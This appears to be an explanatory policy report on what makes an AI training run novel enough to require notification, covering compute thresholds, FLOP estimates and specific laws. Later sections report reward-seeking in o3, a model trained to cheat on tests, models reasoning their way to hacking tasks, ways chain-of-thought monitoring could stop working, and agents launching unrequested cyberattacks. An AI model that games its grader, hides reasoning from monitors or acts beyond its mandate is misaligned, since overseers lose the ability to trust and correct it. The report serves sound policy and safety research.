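# What makes an AI training run new enough that others should be notified

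## What notifying others about a training run means

A training-run notification tells a named recipient that an AI developer or a state has begun, or plans to begin, training an AI model. The recipient might be a regulator, an outside testing organisation, a competing developer or a foreign government. Developers run small experiments all the time, and reporting every one would overwhelm the recipients. A notification rule therefore needs a trigger, which is a condition that determines whether a run must be reported. Most proposals base the trigger on some kind of novelty. The run might be larger than earlier ones, it might use a different design, AI systems might have done much of the work, or the resulting model might be able to do things its predecessors could not.

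### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure, called the architecture. Training sets the parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes this as a process in which a computer exposes the model to a large amount of data and the parameters adapt along the way. A training run is any such process, from a model's first training to later adjustments.

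Developers of large language models usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general collection. This gives the model broad knowledge, but it does not yet reliably carry out requests. All training after that is called post-training. It often starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning typically follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader (such as a program that checks whether code runs) scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can repeat these later stages many times on one pre-trained model.

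The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations it performs. Multiplying two decimal numbers is one such operation. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 of these chips to finish in a week, and more in practice, because chips in real runs fall short of their rated speed.

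There is less agreement about which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually added only about 1 per cent to total training compute. They gave this advice before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning.

### Notices, licences and reports

Under a notice requirement, the developer must tell somebody about the run but can start it the same day, whereas a licence requires waiting for permission, which the authority can refuse.

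The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP of computation. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The European Union's *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* explains that developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing resources well in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell providers to estimate the computation before the large pre-training run begins. A provider can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the procedure doesn't require it to delay or pause the run while the Commission decides.

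Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives an example of permission. It proposes that government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In practice, the line between notice and permission can be unclear. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the Trump administration already runs "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without any explicit statute, because officials decide which standards new models must meet and when companies may release them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting at which the White House and the main companies tried to clear up the resulting confusion. Notices can be affected too, since a developer may well treat a notice as a request for permission if the official who reads it holds other powers over the company.

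A safety report at release differs from notice of a training run because it describes a model that has already been trained. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they make a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models. By the time the report is published, the developer may have been using the model internally for some time.

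Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong. SB 53 treats them as a separate duty, under which developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within set periods (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). EU law also has a duty to report serious incidents, separate from the duty to notify.

### The setting in 2026

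Leading developers now ask for slower progress themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pointed to AI's growing part in building its own successors, and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Other major developers backed the call, as White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported. Most existing duties, however, attach to release or to incidents:

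| Instrument | When the duty arises | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | When the provider knows the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training; covers models bound for the EU market | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | At release; after a critical incident; during internal use, as summaries of risk assessments | The public for release reports; the state emergency office for the rest |
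| White House Accord (September 2026) | During training and deployment, but voluntary | The company's own board and auditors |
| US–China channel (September 2026) | After an AI-related incident | The other government |

The California entry on internal use is based on a California State Assembly analysis, which also says that the summaries are confidential. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before training began, according to another Assembly analysis, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks similar to SB 53. The White House Accord mentions training, and its terms include monitoring and an external audit, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), but it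 creates no regulatory requirement. The only American rule that required notice of planned runs was a 2023 executive order with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Who receives a notice, and what for

The developer's home government is the obvious recipient. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, observes that until recently a state would first hear of a powerful new model from a company's blog post, which left officials to catch up and perhaps to overreact. With some months' warning, a cyber agency can help protect the computing site from espionage during training and prepare defences against misuse of the finished model. Police, schools and retraining services can also prepare. These benefits depend on a competent recipient. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting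 for Frontier AI Development*, want the receiving body to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the legal authority to act on it, and stay impartial. They admit that governments still have to develop this combination of qualities.

Evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, would use a notice mainly for planning. If they know when a run will end, they can keep staff free to test the model, which Belfield thinks could shorten the testing. Amodei proposes going beyond notices by embedding evaluators, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, in each company. They would have ongoing, "employee-like" access and could look at the training process directly.

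Notifying rival developers is more awkward, because a competitor that learns the dates of a run can rearrange its own plans to get ahead of it. Under the reporting scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, developers would receive information only if they contribute it. They would receive information on risks and safeguards, while details of upcoming runs would go only to government. Competition law is another reason for caution. Belfield expects no antitrust concern when a company informs the public or a government, but possible trouble when it privately informs a select group of competitors. But companies that agree to limit their pace need some way of knowing whether the others are complying. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Sending notices through a government or another third party therefore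 looks more workable than notifying rivals directly.

Between states, a notice mainly serves to prevent misreading. A government that sees a rival fill a huge computing site without explanation has to guess why, and it may assume the worst and speed up its own programme. Arms-control treaties provide for advance notice of missile launches for much the same reason. No comparable arrangement exists for AI training. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had earlier discussed early warnings of potential threats. Neither amounts to notice of a training run. A notice can also backfire by revealing to a rival state that it has fallen behind.

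### What a notice contains

The European Commission asks for a short notification that gives the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider arrived at it. Belfield starts from a broader promise, made by sixteen companies at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, to assess risks "before and during training" and to share with trusted bodies, including their home governments, what they could not publish. Belfield's list of what the companies might disclose before a run includes the following:

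| Item | Use to the recipient | Reason to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Evaluators and public services can plan | Competitors can infer the release date |
| Expected computation in FLOP | Shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Gives away costs and likely performance |
| Description of the data | Biological sequence data, for instance, would point to biological abilities | Good data is a competitive asset |
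| Expected capability, and distance from any risk threshold | Government can prepare for particular dangers | Gives away likely performance |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Shows how the developer would notice a surprise | May expose security weaknesses |
| Location and ownership of the computing site | Makes clear who is responsible; helps a government rule out secret runs | May help attackers |

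Belfield also wants companies to name the teams that will test the model and state how long those teams will have, so that outsiders can check afterwards whether the tests took place as promised.

The items in a notice are more useful together because they can be checked against each other. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it. A developer that reports a long run, heavy computation and a large dataset but predicts a modest model would need to explain the mismatch. This makes it harder to misstate one figure, but would not catch a developer who misstated every figure in the same direction. Expected capability is the least certain item, as Belfield accepts that prediction is imperfect and surprises occur in training. The effort of writing a notice seems a weak objection, since companies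 must work out nearly all of this information for their own planning.

Kolt and colleagues add the architecture, the training techniques and the training objective, meaning what the training rewards. A recipient would need those details to apply any definition of novelty that depends on a model's design.

### Why "new" is hard to define

The boundary between one version of a model and the next is rarely clear. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model in January, trains it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks in March, uses its outputs to train a smaller model in May, and trains the original further on new data in July. The July version may be far more capable than the January one, yet it is not obvious which of these steps should count as new runs.

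The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantisation (storing the parameters at lower precision) and merging several models' parameters make it hard to delineate a "model". It treats a model as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, and counts whatever the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. Under this approach, the March and July work does not create a new model, however large the gain, but the provider must keep a running total of the model's computation and notify the Commission if it passes the threshold.

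A different test applies if another company modifies the same model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes a model provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The same work can therefore count as new or not, depending on who does it. California's formula covers a "new" model or a "substantially modified" one, so the difficulty is deciding which modifications are substantial.

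A notification rule must specify which training runs it covers, because someone in the company has to decide whether to send the notice, and a fine may depend on that decision. Any sharp threshold will seem arbitrary for runs just above and below it. EU law presumes systemic risk for a run of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP but not for one of 9.9 × 10^24, though the two hardly differ in danger. A vague standard avoids this problem but leaves the judgement to the developer, who has an interest in the answer.

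### Four questions for any definition

Heim and Koessler list the features that make a measure useful to regulators, including that it tracks risk, developers can measure it early, it is hard to circumvent, and outsiders can verify it. We can judge each definition of a new run by these four features.

1. Does it pick out the runs that matter? A definition can fail by missing a dangerous run, or by catching so many harmless ones that the recipient stops reading closely.
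2. Does the developer know the answer before the run? If the answer arrives only with the finished model, the notice comes too late for most of the preparation that justifies it.
3. Can a developer game it? Gaming here means meeting the wording while defeating the purpose, for instance by dividing one large run into two that each fall below a limit.
4. Can an outsider verify it? A cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code. Confirming that a training method is original would take far more access.

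The answers tend to conflict. Heim and Koessler judge that a model's measured capabilities are a better guide to risk than the computation used to train it, but that they are much harder to establish and aren't available when a first filter has to be applied. For those reasons, they settled on computation in 2024 as a crude signal that a regulator should look more closely, and advised against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

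## Defining novelty by the size of the run

Under the most common definition, a run is new if it uses more than a set number of computing operations. The developer must report any run above that threshold, whatever the model is for and however it is trained. The European Union and three American states use such a threshold to identify the most advanced models, as did the 2023 executive order.

### The case for counting computation

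The argument starts from the scaling laws, which describe how models trained with more computation make smaller errors in predicting the next piece of text. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates this with 231 language models, where larger training runs clearly led to lower error. Models with lower error also tend to do better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler add that more capable models carry more risk, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and because more users depend on them when they fail.

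Each of these links is loose. A model's error can fall smoothly while its ability at a particular task jumps. The risk from a given ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. Erben and colleagues report that computation predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any single one. The recipient of a notice can therefore take a large amount of computation as a sign of a strong model, but can't tell from it whether the model will be good at a particular task such as hacking.

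The stronger arguments for defining novelty by the size of a run are practical. Developers know roughly how much computation a large run will use before it starts, and computation can be compared from one year to the next, whereas tests of ability go out of date. A large run is also hard to hide because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, usually in a data centre whose operator keeps billing records.

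If a developer cuts its computation to stay below the threshold but uses the same training methods, it gets a weaker model. With a threshold based on a test score, the developer could make the model do badly on the test without reducing its abilities.

The amount of computation a run uses also indicates its cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and left out staff and earlier experiments, so the true costs were higher. A threshold at either level therefore exempts nearly all universities and small companies.

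Erben and colleagues largely agree, though the two works are not fully independent because Lennart Heim co-wrote both. They are more specific about the purpose of measuring computation, which they recommend using to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level with less computation.

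### Working out how much computation a run needs

A developer can estimate the computation for pre-training from the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens in the training data, D. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

For each token, the model first makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this step costs about 2N operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and for the whole dataset:

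C = 6 × N × D

Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and a dataset of 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10^13):

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer then spends another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning and other post-training:

7.2 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

Pre-training alone takes this model to seven times the EU's threshold, but it passes 10^26 only if the rule also counts post-training. EU law does, because a recital in the AI Act includes all computation meant to improve the model before release. California's definition also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler advised in 2024 that only pre-training should count, which would keep the model below 10^26. The choice seldom mattered when post-training was tiny, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek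 used about 20 per cent of its computing budget for the R1 model on post-training. In this example, the share is 29 per cent.

Other choices about what to count can also change the total. Erben and colleagues would include any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters and exclude abandoned experiments. They would also exclude computation used by other models to generate synthetic training data because, they argue, the developer can reuse that data elsewhere. The EU's recital, however, expressly lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. A developer near the threshold could follow either approach in good faith, and the choice could determine whether its run crosses the threshold.

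The formula is fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 per cent more. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N stands for the active parameters. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters for each token, pre-training would take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

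A second method calculates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed achieved in practice. Erben and colleagues put that fraction at between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, those chips would need about 127 days for the example's pre-training. A site with 100,000 of them would need three weeks.

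The two methods can disagree by a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. Their estimates are accurate enough to give a recipient the general scale of a run, but not to determine whether the example is above or below 10^26.

### Which rules require notice of a run

A threshold can trigger a notice, or it can only define which models a law covers. The 2023 executive order required companies to give notice of planned and ongoing work above a threshold of 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of safety tests. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to report every quarter on runs under way or planned for the next six months. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

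For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this made sense. Specialised biological models generally need about a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose ones, so a low threshold can cover many laboratories. Data quality also matters more for these models, and little research has examined whether extra computation reliably makes them more capable.

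The EU's threshold also triggers a notice, but it doesn't alone decide which models are designated as posing systemic risk. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 52*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the Commission can reject a provider's argument that its model poses no such risk if the evidence is too weak. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as the model's size, training data and number of users. It can do the same if it discovers a model that the provider should have reported. After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

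The European Commission has had more power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

American state laws use the compute threshold mainly to determine which models and companies they cover. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Starting a run triggers none of its duties, so a developer can begin one of any size without telling the state. New York's RAISE Act originally included a minimum computing cost of $100 million and a clause on distilled models in its definition. According to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition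 Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, New York dropped both in March in favour of California's language, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. Neither the New York nor the Illinois law appears to require notice before a run begins. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would bring the definition into federal law.

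Treaty proposals can set the threshold much lower. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement. States would report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international body before it began, and would prohibit anything larger. Post-training would have its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 times the proposed maximum. The institute wants to stop AI from becoming more capable at all, so its reporting requirement covers runs that developers today would consider small.

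| Instrument | Threshold in FLOP | Effect of crossing it | Notice of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Company reports its training plans, security and test results | Yes, including planned runs |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | Yes, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it |
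| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Model falls within the law's definition | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same definition as California's | Apparently not |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same definition as California's | Apparently not |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft (2025) | 10^22 | State reports the run to an international body | Yes, before the run |
| Same draft, upper tier | 10^24 | Prohibition | Does not arise |

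### How a fixed threshold ages

The main objection to all these figures is that they measure size, and an exceptional size soon becomes ordinary. When the Biden administration chose 10^26, no model on the market had reached it. The first that Epoch AI recorded above that level was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. The EU's lower figure, 10^25, became ordinary sooner. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could identify one model officially reported to have crossed it, a few others that probably had, and perhaps a handful more. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 and mentions 22 more that might belong there.

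Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 estimate how many models will exceed a given compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest run in each future year, assumes that other models will be distributed below it in the pattern that has held since 2010, and counts how many exceed the threshold. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also models how releases will be distributed by training compute and counts those above each threshold.

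| Forecast | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by the start of 2027 | Not given here | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, by 2030 | Not given here | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

The exact numbers are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed the EU's threshold on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 models to 2,007. But the count rises steeply in every scenario, including the one in which investment stalls. Epoch AI's figures probably underestimate how many notices a rule would produce, because they cover only notable, publicly known models and count all models built on the same pre-trained model, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as one. A rule that treated each large post-training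 run as a new event would produce more notices.

How much this matters depends on what a notice triggers. In the EU, crossing the threshold brings model evaluations, risk assessments and security duties, and Erben and colleagues worry that the regulator won't have enough staff to check them. A regulator that required only a two-page form could handle 200 forms over several years, but the reader would no longer learn much from them. The first run above 10^26 was news to any government, but by the hundredth, the recipient would need another way to find the few that deserved attention.

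Erben and colleagues ask which of two aims a regulator has. If it wants to see what is coming, only the first models to reach a new size are of interest. If it wants to cover every model with a certain level of ability, the hundredth such model matters as much as the first. A notification rule based on novelty serves the first aim, and a fixed size threshold suits such a rule only for a while.

A fixed threshold can also miss capable models. Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and distillation lets a small run produce a model with some of a larger model's abilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20 would. They thought such gains would rarely let a small model overtake one with far more pre-training, but that judgement predates the growth of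 reinforcement learning and now looks less secure.

These two problems need opposite fixes. To keep catching the same level of ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as methods improve. But a lower threshold covers many more developers, and the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, which brings in still more and is a reason to raise the threshold. No single adjustment solves both problems, so Erben and colleagues favour giving up on a constant level of ability and concentrating on the leading models. In 2025 they recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26.

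The Commission could make that change itself, because the AI Act lets it amend the threshold without new legislation, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The Center for Data Innovation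 still gave the figure as 10^25 at the end of August.

### A threshold that follows the largest runs

The obvious alternative to a fixed threshold is one that changes automatically. Heim and Koessler describe two versions of this relative threshold. One equals the computation used to train the largest model so far, so only record-breaking runs count. The other is a tenth of that amount, so it covers the leaders and their closest rivals.

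The first version is closest to the ordinary meaning of "new" and would produce very few notices. But it would leave governments uninformed about every developer except the front-runner, even one that had just come within a few per cent of the record. The second version is therefore more useful. Kumar and Manning estimate that it would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Epoch AI similarly projects that, in its median scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the largest run's computation, although more than 200 models will have exceeded 10^26 by then. The count stays low because the threshold rises as the leading developers' runs grow.

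EU law arguably contains this idea already. The AI Act's underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The figure of 10^25 is a stand-in for that test. On Heim and Koessler's reading, the Commission would need to keep raising the figure to match the definition.

Under a relative threshold, a developer planning a run cannot know whether it will have to send a notice, because that depends on what its competitors do. If the largest run so far is Grok 3, at Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, or 4.6 × 10^25. The example model's total of 1.02 × 10^26 is above it, so the developer must send a notice. But if the developer plans the same run a year ahead, and the largest run grows 4.6-fold in the meantime, in line with the trend, the threshold rises to 2.1 × 10^26 and the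 run is exempt.

A company may not be able to find out afterwards how its run compares with others' either, because many companies keep the size of their runs secret. Epoch AI couldn't estimate the computation used to train OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when it infers computation from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator would have to collect the sizes confidentially and publish the resulting threshold. Erben and colleagues also warn that a leading company might time its disclosures to shift the threshold.

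A moving threshold can rise past a level that is dangerous in absolute terms. If runs of 10^26 FLOP turned out to produce models that could help a novice build a biological weapon, those runs would drop out of the reporting system once somebody else had trained a model a hundred times larger, even though they would be just as dangerous as before. If the leading developers slow down, as several of them now propose, the threshold stops rising, the followers catch up, and the recipient gets more and more notices of runs that repeat what the leaders have already done.

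Some of the lost predictability can be recovered. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the general growth trend instead of to one company's record, so that a single surprise would affect it less. They also suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that developers can plan runs that take two to six months. They consider holding reviews twice a year but lean towards a permanent expert body that could act at any time, though they accept that this would leave companies less certain.

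A regulator could also fix the number for a set period and then recalculate it. Suppose it announces each January that the threshold for the year is a tenth of the largest run to date. Every developer would know the figure in advance. If the largest run kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the threshold would fall to about a forty-sixth of the record by December, and the rule would cover many followers as well as the leaders. Recalculating every six months would keep the threshold above roughly a twenty-first of the record, but a developer planning a long run might then have to allow for a change before the run finished.

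## Defining novelty by a new architecture or training objective

Two training runs of the same size can produce very different systems. A developer might use 10^26 FLOP to train an improved version of last year's model, then use the same amount to train a model that reasons in a form nobody can read. A size threshold treats the two runs alike. An alternative is to require notice when a developer changes the model's architecture or training objective.

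### Why a change of method matters at any size

Before releasing a model, a developer collects evidence that it is safe, such as test results, experience with earlier models, and monitoring that has caught misbehaviour before. This evidence comes from systems built in a particular way, so some of it may not apply to a model that works differently, even if the new model is smaller than the old one.

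The clearest example is the monitoring of written reasoning. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and a second program can read this text, called the chain of thought, and flag signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading developers and several safety organisations, reports that models which cheat on a task often write that they are doing so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore catch misbehaviour that a monitor of actions alone would miss.

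Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this works. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, models tend to write it out anyway, but a future model could lose or suppress this tendency. Even at best, the method has limits, because a model can write harmless-looking text while the reasoning that matters happens elsewhere.

Developers may come to base much of their safety argument on this kind of monitoring. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that, for such an argument to work, the most advanced systems would have to remain language models with readable reasoning, and developers would have to show that their models could not cause a catastrophe without writing out their reasoning. A developer that switched to a different kind of model would have to rebuild its argument, and a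 government that relied on the old one would want to know about the switch.

### From written reasoning to internal vectors

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text, and runs through the layers again.

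Within this process, information only moves up the stack. Korbak and colleagues explain that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only through the token the model writes. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most 100 steps in sequence before it has to write something, so a calculation that needs 5,000 such steps must pass through written text at least 49 times. On hard tasks, the text serves as the model's working memory. People can usually understand it because pre-training taught the model to use words much as people do, but this isn't guaranteed to last.

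Korbak and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 with architectures that remove this constraint. A latent-reasoning model can feed its final vector back into its first layer without turning it into a token. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers many times before it outputs each token. If 50 of its 100 layers run 40 times, the model can carry out 2,050 sequential steps per token. Such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

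A vector can also hold far more information than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 131,072 bits. The model would probably use only a fraction of that space, but no dictionary exists for translating the contents into words. Korbak and colleagues suggest that hybrid designs might keep some of the reasoning visible, but leave open how much monitoring would still be possible.

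Readable reasoning can lose its value for monitoring a model without any change of architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that recent frontier models can already do enough without written reasoning that this monitoring may not remain viable. A rule that covered only new architectures would miss that gradual change.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters after release, would also depart from current practice. Most models today have fixed parameters once training ends, so developers can test the same model before release that people later use. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent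 must constantly update its picture of the world. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, though Sutton thinks it can be solved. Until then, a model that learns from its users might also overwrite its safety training.

Continual learning is hard to cover with any rule based on training runs, because the run never ends. The European Commission's method of keeping a running total would show how much computation the learning had used, but not what the model had learned or whether last month's test results still applied to it.

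### From predicting text to earning rewards

In recent years, changes in architecture have mattered less than changes in what developers train models to do. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes the history of language models since GPT-2 as mainly one of changes in objectives, data and scale rather than architecture.

The original objective was to predict text. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and training penalises it by −log p. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. A model trained this way learns to imitate the people who wrote the text.

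Developers then added human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce answers the second model scores highly. Training now rewards answers that look good to raters, which are usually, but not always, good answers.

Automatically checked rewards are the method behind OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. A program grades the model's answers, for instance by comparing its solution to a maths problem with the correct one, so the model can train on far more attempts than people could judge. But the reward depends only on the result, so the model isn't rewarded for keeping its reasoning legible. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models rewarded for results drifted away from understandable English.

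Self-play removes people from more of the training process. A model competes against copies of itself, or attempts tasks that another copy sets, so the difficulty rises as the model improves. Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo learned partly this way. Self-play may produce strategies that no person has ever demonstrated, which makes it harder to know what to test for.

Training can also damage readable reasoning through practices that wouldn't look like a new objective to an outsider. A developer may reward the reasoning for being short or inoffensive, which may make the text a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer. A developer may also use a monitor to find and repair tasks on which the model cheats. Korbak and colleagues suspect that, over many runs, this could favour cheating that the monitor doesn't notice.

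### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

A change of objective can also affect which goal a model learns to pursue. A model that a grader rewards for completing programming tasks might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader checks and aim for that. Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so developers can't distinguish them with an ordinary test.

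*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and measured how much their behaviour differed. They used training documents because a model that reads such a preference in its instructions may suspect a test.

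They applied this method to saved versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The model could finish one programming exercise only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 trials per condition.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
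|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested trivial preferences about programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed little between versions, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

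A second experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The unmodified model's behaviour shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards whatever the documents said the grader preferred. The behaviour of a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

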